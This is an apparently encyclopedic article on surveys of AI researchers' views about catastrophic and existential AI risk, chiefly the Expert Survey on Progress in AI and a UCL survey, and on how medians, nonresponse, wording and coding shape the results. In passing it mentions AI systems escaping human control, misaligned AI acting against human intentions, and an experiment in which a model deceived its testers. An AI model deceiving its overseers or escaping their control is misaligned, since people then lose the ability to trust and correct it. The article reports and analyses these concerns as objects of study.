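# Expert agreement on the risks of advanced AI, and how the public perceives it

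## What it means for experts to agree about AI risk

Researchers who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and their published estimates of the chance range from almost zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the estimates of eleven well-known people in the debate. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99.9%, while Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning, puts it below 0.01%. The research field of AI safety studies this possibility, and since 2023 governments have held summits about AI risk and backed an international scientific report on it. Politicians, journalists and campaigners often have to summarize expert opinion in one line. Some write that experts agree the risk is serious and others that experts are divided, and both can support their summary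 with the same evidence.

Statements like these combine three separate questions: what experts believe about the risk, what the public thinks experts believe, and what the public itself believes about the risk. Answering the first requires surveying experts, and answering the second requires asking the public to guess what experts think. Asking people how worried they are doesn't answer either one. The three answers can also differ from one another. Someone may believe that nearly every AI researcher expects a disaster and conclude that AI researchers are prone to panic, while someone else may be frightened of AI without knowing what researchers think.

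Measured agreement is the share of experts who say they hold a view when asked. Perceived agreement is a member of the public's estimate of the share who hold it. The perception gap is perceived agreement minus measured agreement. Suppose 70% of a group of AI researchers say AI could cause human extinction, and a person guesses 40%. The gap is minus 30 percentage points, so this person underestimates the agreement; a guess of 90% would give plus 20. Psychologists have studied such gaps for years in climate change research, testing whether telling people the measured figure changes their minds. The subtraction makes sense only if both numbers concern the same statement and the same experts, which is harder to ensure than it seems. For example, a guess about how many "scientists" are "worried about AI" can't be compared with the share of conference authors who put the chance of extinction at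 10% or more.

### Which experts, which risk, and what counts as agreeing

The sentence "experts agree that AI poses serious risks" is true or false only once someone specifies who the experts are, which risk they have in mind and what they did that counts as agreeing.

Researchers have defined "expert" in quite different ways. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, contacted people who had posted preprints, which are papers put online without waiting for peer review. This brought in scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, included graduate students and engineers.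 ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's own probability that AI ends in catastrophe.) Other studies survey company employees or practised forecasters.

Each way of choosing experts has a drawback. Someone who trains image-recognition systems knows a great deal about machine learning but may never have thought seriously about extinction. An AI safety researcher may have thought about it for years, but may also have entered the field because they were already worried. In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27 on a five-point scale where 5 meant strong agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so their exact average deserves little weight, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

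People disagree about who counts as an "AI safety researcher". AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm, including loss of human control, and how to prevent it. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) contrasts a broad conception of the field, which admits any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, with a narrow one, which admits only work on catastrophic harm from future systems. The broad conception includes people who study biased algorithms or invasions of privacy, most of whom the narrow one excludes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad conception, partly because the boundary of a field affects whom governments and the public treat as its experts. The results of a survey of "AI safety experts" could therefore depend on which definition is used to choose the respondents.

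The word "risk" can also refer to different harms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from a chatbot making up facts to loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society and include job losses. The report defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a "serious risk" could be a near-certain harm of moderate size, such as more convincing scams, or a remote chance of an enormous harm.

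A catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale. Studies set the threshold in different places, so readers need to know how large the harm has to be before they can interpret a percentage for "catastrophe". An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. People could survive an existential catastrophe, for example if AI systems permanently took over every important decision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that people use "doom" to mean existential catastrophe, extinction, or permanent disempowerment. Yampolskiy and LeCun would disagree under any of these definitions, but differences in definition might well explain why one person says 10% and another 20%.

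Experts agree much more about some of these risks than about others. Bengio and colleagues treat criminal use of AI as a documented fact, but report that economists disagree about how much AI will reduce employment. Bommasani (2025) observes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

Even when the same experts consider the same risk, they could agree on its probability, on whether it is a priority, or on whether somebody should act. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may find that intolerable and want a treaty, while another who puts it at 20% may oppose any slowdown because less careful developers would take the lead. Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least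 a fifth of respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention. When O’Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3% of respondents named existential risk. A researcher could name misinformation and still put a 10% chance on extinction, so the 3% figure is some evidence about priorities but very little about probabilities.

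Arguments for action often combine these different kinds of agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against human intentions, are a significant threat that people should address. Its supporting evidence includes a 2023 statement with hundreds of signatories that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, a 20% estimate by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The signatures show that many prominent people will call the risk a priority, but not what share of the field they represent, and Bengio's estimate is one person's view. The survey does measure a share of its respondents, but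 38% is a minority, and the question assumed that machines come to outperform humans at every task. All of this is good evidence that concern is common and respectable among AI researchers, but it doesn't establish a consensus.

### Medians, missing answers and wording

Most figures for expert opinion come from surveys, and a few features of surveys account for much of the confusion about them.

When researchers ask for a probability of disaster, the answers tend to be skewed, with most low and a few very high. Ten invented answers, in percent, might be 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 90. The median is the middle of the list, here halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by ten, which is 16.9%. Most of the difference comes from the two highest answers. If the 90% answer had been 20%, the mean would fall to 9.9% and the median would stay at 5%.

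A journalist could accurately report these ten answers by saying that the typical expert puts the risk at 5%, that experts on average put it at 17%, or that four in ten experts see at least a 10% chance of disaster. These statements leave very different impressions. The median describes the middle of the group, regardless of how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. The mean gives weight to the extremes, but here it is a number that nobody gave and that eight of the ten people would consider too high. When answers are skewed, it is best to see the median, the mean and the spread. The invented answers are close to a real result. On one question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

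The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. Grace and colleagues emailed 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 did not work, and received 2,778 responses from the remaining 18,459, a rate of 15%. O’Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%. Low rates are normal in large surveys of scientists and do not by themselves make a result wrong, but they can allow nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from those who do not. Suppose 1,000 researchers are invited, 150 reply, and 90 of those, or 60%, say they are worried about extinction. If only 30% of the 850 who did not reply share the worry, the true figure for all 1,000 is about 35%. The survey alone cannot rule out a true figure as low as 9%, if none of the 850 share the worry, or as high as 94%, if all of them do.

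Researchers can make it less likely that people's opinions affect whether they reply to a survey, and then check for signs that they did. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague about the subject for this reason, and they found no bias large enough to matter much in the checks they ran. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard University gave a median answer of around 50% to a version of the same extinction question before the event. The paper gives self-selection as one likely reason this was higher than the AI researchers' 5%, along with differences in wording, answer format, population and date.

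A framing effect occurs when the wording of a question changes people's answers, even though the question asks the same thing. The change can be large. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, warn climate scientists that readers take a 10% chance of dying more negatively than a 90% chance of surviving, although the two are equivalent. Grace and colleagues found a framing effect among experts. They asked some respondents how many years it would take until machines had a given chance of outdoing humans at every task, and asked others how likely this was within a given number of years. Both versions should draw out the same belief, but answers to one version put even odds 17 years away and answers to the other put them 34 years away.

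When two questions are about different events, such as extinction at any time and extinction within 100 years, the answers should differ even without a framing effect.

### Agreement on findings and agreement on forecasts

People who ask whether experts agree about AI often have climate change in mind. Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence built up over time. The agreement that human activity is warming the planet meets that definition, because scientists reached it as a result of measurements.

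The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates evidence and agreement separately. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Authors may state a finding as fact where evidence and understanding are overwhelming. A finding can also be rated as having high agreement but limited evidence, which a count of the experts who agree would not show.

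A claim that advanced AI will, or will not, cause a catastrophe is a forecast about technology that does not yet exist. Climate science makes forecasts too, but its models can be checked against a long record of past climate, and no such record exists for superhuman machines. According to Bengio and colleagues, harms from AI-generated media and from software vulnerabilities have robust empirical support, while the case for risks from future capabilities relies on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. So experts could reach a consensus on some AI risks, much as climate scientists did on warming, and still lack the evidence to reach one on extinction.

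Counting papers works as a measure of expert agreement when the papers report results about something that has already happened. For example, a reviewer can collect studies of recent warming and count how many support a human cause. But no paper can report whether a future AI system will escape human control. Papers can at most report related evidence, such as an experiment in which a model deceived its testers, and two researchers may accept every detail of that experiment but disagree about what it implies for much more powerful systems. The count would also depend on who chooses to write about the subject. Researchers who fear a catastrophe have a reason to publish on it, while those who think it far-fetched mostly publish on other topics, so the count would miss their dissent.

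These forecasts also have several steps, and people can agree on one but disagree on the next. Imagine two researchers who both think that AI able to outperform humans at everything would bring a 25% chance of catastrophe. One gives such AI an 80% chance of arriving this century and the other gives it 4%. Leaving aside other routes to catastrophe, their overall estimates are 20% and 1%, even though they agree about how dangerous the technology would be. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to judge the certainty of a cause separately from the certainty of its effect, and that advice is particularly relevant here.

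Instead of counting papers, one can ask experts directly or bring them together to debate. The IPCC brings them together. Its authors do not vote, and where they cannot agree, they describe the disagreement in the report. Bommasani found no established process of this kind for AI policy, though that paper predates the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which takes the IPCC as a model. Bommasani also cites critics who say that seeking consensus leads IPCC authors to focus on expected outcomes, on which they can agree, rather than extreme ones. A lack of consensus on extinction is therefore not evidence that the chance of it is small.

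Asking experts directly is also limited by how well they can forecast. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI but are not known to be unusually skilled at forecasting. They add that when answers to the same question differ widely, only some of them can be close to the truth.

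## Surveys that ask AI researchers for the probability of disaster

The best-known estimates by AI researchers of the probability of catastrophe come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but the 2024 results do not appear to be public yet. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote that they were "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey's methods. The 2023 round is still the usual reference point. For instance, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put one of the survey's questions to 241 AI language models and compared their answers with those researchers gave in 2023. The researchers' answers are now three years old, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

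### How the 2023 round worked

Grace and colleagues published their peer-reviewed account of the 2023 round in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. They defined experts as people who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. They collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 92% of them, and wrote to each person individually. A survey that spreads through forwarded links tends to reach people who already care about its subject, and writing to everyone on a fixed list avoids this. The invitation was deliberately vague, describing the topic as "the future of AI progress". Grace and colleagues offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that this raised the response rate substantially. The survey took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people responded.

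Each respondent saw only a random selection of the survey's questions and, for some topics, one of several wordings of the same question. This kept the survey short and allowed the wordings to be compared. Since chance decided who saw which wording, the groups should have held much the same views on average, so a large difference in their answers suggests that the wording caused it. Random assignment also explains why only 1,321 people answered the best-known extinction question. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, although some critics took the smaller number to mean that more than half of the respondents had skipped the extinction question.

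Nearly all respondents answered two questions about outcomes on the scale of extinction. In one, they were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run impacts on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

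The other question came near the end and asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It had three wordings. The most widely used one gave the cause as "future AI advances" and set no time limit. The second replaced this cause with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third kept "future AI advances" but added "within the next 100 years". None told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist.

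| Question (2023 round) | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

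### What the respondents said

On every question, at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, and between 38% and 51% gave 10% or more. The 100-year limit made little difference, but naming loss of control as the cause doubled the median and raised the mean by about three percentage points. This is odd, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The groups were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps respondents found disaster easier to imagine when the question gave a specific cause.

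The mean probability of disaster was 9% when respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, well below the 16.2% on the wording without that assumption. This is another odd result, because anyone who doubts that such machines will ever exist should give a higher probability when told to assume them. The format might explain it, since people who have to divide 100 points among five outcomes may be reluctant to put many on any one of them. The median was 5% on both questions, so it seems to depend less on format than the mean does.

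The mean answer of 16.2% is well above the median of 5% because of high answers in the upper half. Half of the 1,321 respondents gave 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half contributed at least 13.7 points, which means their answers averaged at least 27%. Grace and colleagues also report that the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, so about a quarter of respondents gave 19% or more.

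Many respondents were optimistic about AI and still took extinction seriously. In the question with five outcomes, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. A respondent could, for example, give 60% to the two good outcomes combined, 20% to the neutral one, 10% to "bad on balance" and 10% to "extremely bad". That respondent would be an optimist and also one of the 38% who see at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction.

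The survey also asked respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh. Grace and colleagues also asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Since 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, a fair number must hold both views. They presumably think the public is worried about the wrong things, or for the wrong reasons.

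Respondents agreed much more about safety research than about the pace of development. Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. But 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but they asked different people different questions, so their results do not by themselves show a trend.

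### Earlier rounds and similar surveys

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 survey, with 738 respondents from two conferences, took place before the release of ChatGPT and the 2023 public letters about AI risk, so the 2023 answers can't simply be a reaction to that publicity. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38% between 2022 and 2023, even though the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. When the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

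Surveys by other teams have found somewhat less concern. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors answered a question with the same five outcomes and gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who work on language, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, though agreeing that this is plausible does not imply a specific probability.

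Surveys that set a lower threshold for catastrophe can report much higher probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 AI experts, consulted in late 2025, judged 18 of 24 risks to have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and an event could reach either threshold without coming close to human extinction.

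### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the 2023 round but declined after reading the questions. He says in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an early 2024 article in Scientific American, that many of them take "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objects in particular to the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which some AI researchers don't expect. He argues that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

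Grace told the magazine that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, and that four differently worded questions gave similar results. Neither reply addresses the assumption Dietterich objects to. The survey results are a better answer, because the three questions about extinction do not contain that assumption and their medians were just as high or higher. His objection does apply to the 38% figure, which comes from the question that contains the assumption.

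The data partly support Dietterich's broader suspicion that a survey focused on disaster will produce worrying numbers. The mean estimate was 9% when extinction was one example within a list of five outcomes, and 16.2% when respondents considered it by itself. Asking about disaster in isolation may therefore push up the higher answers, though it does not seem to have moved the median.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that the questions do not specify how extinction would happen, what the AI would be capable of or when. Grace concedes much of this, writing that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction and how much for severe disempowerment or other terrible outcomes. She adds that the share for literal extinction may be low, since some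 respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments. Headlines in January 2024 were therefore wrong to present the median of 5% as an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Since 85% of the people contacted did not take part, those who did could have been unusually worried. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to respond, but argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that there were too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, as one would expect a safety researcher to say. Respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. People who have hardly thought about a topic are unlikely to answer a survey to promote a view on it, so this is good evidence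 that the 5% median was not caused by especially worried people choosing to respond.

About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so at most about 5% could have left in annoyance at the extinction questions. Grace also considers a worst case in which those who left early were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the final extinction question. The median would still be 5%, because many people gave exactly that answer.

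These checks reveal much less about sceptics who, like Dietterich, never answered a question, because removing the most interested people from the sample does not add those who stayed away. In 2024 Grace gave people who declined the survey a way to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. She suggests that opinions could account for something like 10% of refusals, though she doubts the figure is that high, and says the effect on the results would be small.

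A rough calculation supports her, but only narrowly. Suppose that 10% of the people who did not respond were sceptics who would have answered 0%, and that the rest resembled the respondents, with no comparable group of worried researchers missing. The share who give at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome would fall from 58% to 53%. If the sceptics made up 16% of those who did not respond, the share would fall to half. With any more, the median would drop below 5%, and it would be wrong to say that *most* AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of such an outcome. The finding that a large minority sees a considerable risk is safer, because even with 16% sceptics, the share who give at least 10% on the most widely used extinction wording would fall only from 47% to about 41%.

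Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who did not respond. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had suspected that such surveys attract junior researchers, who get less email. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. This probably had little effect on the results, because 56% of respondents with more than 10,000 citations gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was somewhat lower, at 48%, for respondents with more than twenty years in their field. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for Europe and North America. A sample that represented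 them fully might therefore be slightly more worried.

Mitchell also pointed out that the survey leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace's FAQ does not address this. Researchers who publish at those conferences study harms from AI professionally, and they may well rank the risks differently from authors at the six mostly technical venues the survey covers.

Some researchers told Scientific American that the survey's funding might have influenced its questions. The funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation with links to effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources for the greatest possible benefit and has come to treat AI as an existential threat. Grace answers that funding for such work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money pays respondents to reduce bias. Grace and colleagues also registered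 their plan in advance and put the anonymised data online, so outsiders can check the analysis. This makes the results hard to distort, but a team with other sponsors might still have chosen different questions.

### Can AI researchers forecast this at all?

Dietterich doubts that most respondents did any careful risk analysis before giving a number, and the survey did not ask them to justify it. Shendruk (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Stop trusting the extinction math* about the estimates that people in the AI industry give in public. She argues that a figure such as 10% sounds scientific but is not based on data.

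The survey provides evidence for this objection. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked another group the same about every *occupation*. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Respondents gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Forecasts that shift by 69 years when the question changes slightly are not a reliable guide to timing, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same people to be better at judging the chance of extinction.

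People who are not used to thinking about small probabilities may also write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of the existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that somebody who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that only one study has found the effect, and that respondents who have thought more about the subject give slightly higher numbers. The point about rounding is convincing. The last point is weaker because worry may lead people to think more about the subject, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. They did not show their respondents examples of rare events, so nobody knows how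 far the answers would have fallen.

Grace hardly disputes the general objection about forecasting skill. She describes the answers as rough estimates and gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. First, the survey disproves the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, stated or not, and the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. The first reason is sound even if every respondent is a poor forecaster, because it concerns what researchers believe. The second depends on whether errors cancel out when many people guess, which can happen when people err in different directions but not when they share the same mistaken assumptions or are all reacting to the same wording. Grace advises responding to the figures with more dedicated analysis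 of the risks before acting on the exact numbers, which is close to what Dietterich wanted.

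## Surveys that ask AI researchers what worries them

Some social scientists think that asking AI experts for probabilities is a poor way to learn their views. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London object that the Expert Survey on Progress in AI treats respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its percentages hide how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. Their own survey asked AI researchers about worries, benefits and responsibilities instead. Only 3% named existential risk as the thing that most worries them about AI. In the 2023 Expert Survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave extinction or a similarly bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Both results can be correct because the surveys asked different questions.

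### The University College London survey

No complete list of AI researchers exists, so the UCL team compiled its own from an online archive of preprints. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories, identified 165,226 authors, and emailed 99,516 of them at random. The survey ran in English only from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team did not pay respondents. The press reported some of the results in April 2025, but the paper is dated March 2026, more than a year and a half after the survey closed.

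About three-quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the same share said their job mostly involves AI. They worked in 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). Preprint authors from any field could receive an invitation, so the sample extends further beyond core machine learning than the Expert Survey's does.

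Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The 7.6% response rate that O'Donovan and colleagues report matches the share who started, while 5.3% finished. The team analysed only completed surveys from people who had also agreed to a consent form, which left 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. Of these, 3,718 wrote a reply to the question about their greatest worry, so the 3% figure is based on answers from fewer than one in 25 of the people invited.

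O'Donovan and colleagues expect some self-selection, but their paper does not compare respondents with non-respondents. Grace and colleagues did make that comparison for the Expert Survey. Researchers who fear extinction and researchers who are tired of hearing about it may both be keen to answer a survey about AI, so it is hard to guess the direction of any bias.

Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the survey's main coder, describes spending a summer reading the answers and sorting them by hand, after experiments with automated methods. The team used 51 categories and could assign each answer to up to three. The table gives the four largest categories and the five closest to the fear of losing control of advanced AI.

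| Category | Share of the 3,718 answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

No single worry dominates. Existential risk ranks sixteenth, with about 126 answers, but every category is small when people can name anything. The percentages add up to about 137% because some answers fall into more than one category. The average category gets a little under 3%, and existential risk is slightly above that.

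The 3.4% also depends on how the coders sorted the answers. They put an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment, although the Expert Survey's extinction question also covers severe and permanent disempowerment. They counted a worry about giving AI high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with human interests as alignment and control. Karanam accepts that the 3% figure is incomplete, partly because more people wrote about control or alignment than about existential risk. The five related categories add up to 12%. That is an upper limit on the share of researchers who worry most about something in this area, because some answers may be in two categories and some, such as "I think the most interesting one is AGI", hardly express a fear of catastrophe.

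The categories also mostly describe causes and kinds of harm, not how large the harm would be. An answer saying that terrorists could use AI to start a pandemic would probably count under malicious use. Karanam notes that few respondents who mentioned misuse described a specific case. The paper's sample answer for malicious use is from a respondent who rejects the idea of a rogue AI and worries about armed forces and greedy companies. The table doesn't show how many of the other answers in that category were about deaths on a very large scale.

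### How 3% and 40% can describe the same people

In a hypothetical survey, 100 AI researchers each give a probability that AI will cause human extinction and name one top worry. Forty of them put the probability at 10% or more.

| Top worry | Gave extinction less than 10% | Gave extinction 10% or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Losing control of AI | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Malicious use or misuse | 13 | 8 | 21 |
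| Misinformation | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Jobs | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Something else | 37 | 19 | 56 |
| **All researchers** | **60** | **40** | **100** |

When asked what worries them most, 3% of these researchers name extinction, but 40% see at least a 10% chance of it when asked for a probability. The two results are consistent because 37% of the researchers see at least that chance but name a different top worry.

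They could have sensible reasons for this. One of the eight who name malicious use or misuse might put the chance of extinction this century at 10%, and also be nearly certain that criminals will use AI to defraud elderly people next year. Asked for a single worry, this researcher would name the nearer and more likely harm. Another might give the same estimate for extinction but think nothing can be done about it, and worry more about the biased hiring software their own team is building. A third might expect extinction to come through an engineered virus and write "terrorists", which a coder would count as malicious use.

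The share who name extinction as their top worry is therefore a very poor measure of how likely researchers think it is. The first pollster would report 3% whether the other 97 researchers all gave extinction no chance or all gave it a 50% chance.

In the UCL survey, which asked AI researchers what concerned them most, 8.8% of the answers were about misinformation. That doesn't mean the rest were relaxed about it, since 86% of respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same applies to extinction. In the title of an article on the UCL survey, Karanam answers the question of whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat with "Our survey suggests not", but the survey could show only that few of them are *most* concerned about it.

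The invented table shows only that the two results are compatible; real researchers may not resemble it. The UCL survey and the Expert Survey reached different people about eight months apart, and the UCL sample probably includes more people who use AI as a tool and have no particular view on extinction. This might explain some of the gap between 3% and 40%, but measuring how much would require asking one large sample both questions.

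Different questions about AI risk measure different things, and none of them can stand in for the rest.

| Survey | What respondents judged | What the answer measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | The one thing that worries them most | Which worry ranks first | 3.4% of answers concern existential risk |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | Overall judgement of AI | 9% say the risks are greater |
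| Grace and colleagues | The chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome | Estimated probability | 38% to 51% give at least 10% |
| Field | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Whether the risk deserves attention | More than three-quarters agree |

Only 3% of respondents mentioned extinction when they could name any concern, which is good evidence against the claim that AI researchers are preoccupied with it. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", whose dangers come mainly from how people use it, rather than as a potential superintelligence. Nearly a quarter of the answers do concern misuse, overuse or uncritical use. But 51% of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is inevitable, and only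 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so some may have had something modest in mind. Even so, many of these researchers seem to expect a very unusual technology while worrying, for now, about ordinary harms.

### Researchers and the public on benefits and harms

In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said that the risks outweigh the benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compare this with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public, in which 57% chose one of the more favourable answers and 28% said the risks were greater. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from all over the world and answered a year later, though the team found no substantial differences on major issues between researchers in the UK and those elsewhere.

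If 40 of 100 hypothetical researchers give extinction a chance of 10% or more, and only nine of the 100 say that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, then at least 31 see a real chance of extinction and still think the benefits are at least as large as the risks. Some might be thinking only of the AI systems they use today when they compare the two. Others might expect advanced AI to cure most diseases and consider the risk worth taking. Still others might write down "10%" without believing it firmly enough for it to affect their other opinions, which would support the critics who distrust such numbers. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

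Surveys show that AI researchers often see both great danger and great promise in AI. Luye Bao and two colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists for a 2025 study, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. Bao's team used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group of scientists, at 40.9%, was "ambivalent", meaning that they perceived both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists were "positive", compared with 4.4% of the public, while 9.5% of scientists and 25.3% of the public were "sceptical". Most of the rest, 28.8% of scientists and 45.9% of the public, were "ambiguous".

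A single question about the balance of risks and benefits can't distinguish an ambivalent scientist from one who sees hardly any risk, because both may say that the benefits are at least as large as the risks. The 87% in the UCL survey probably includes many of each, so it doesn't measure the share of researchers who consider AI safe.

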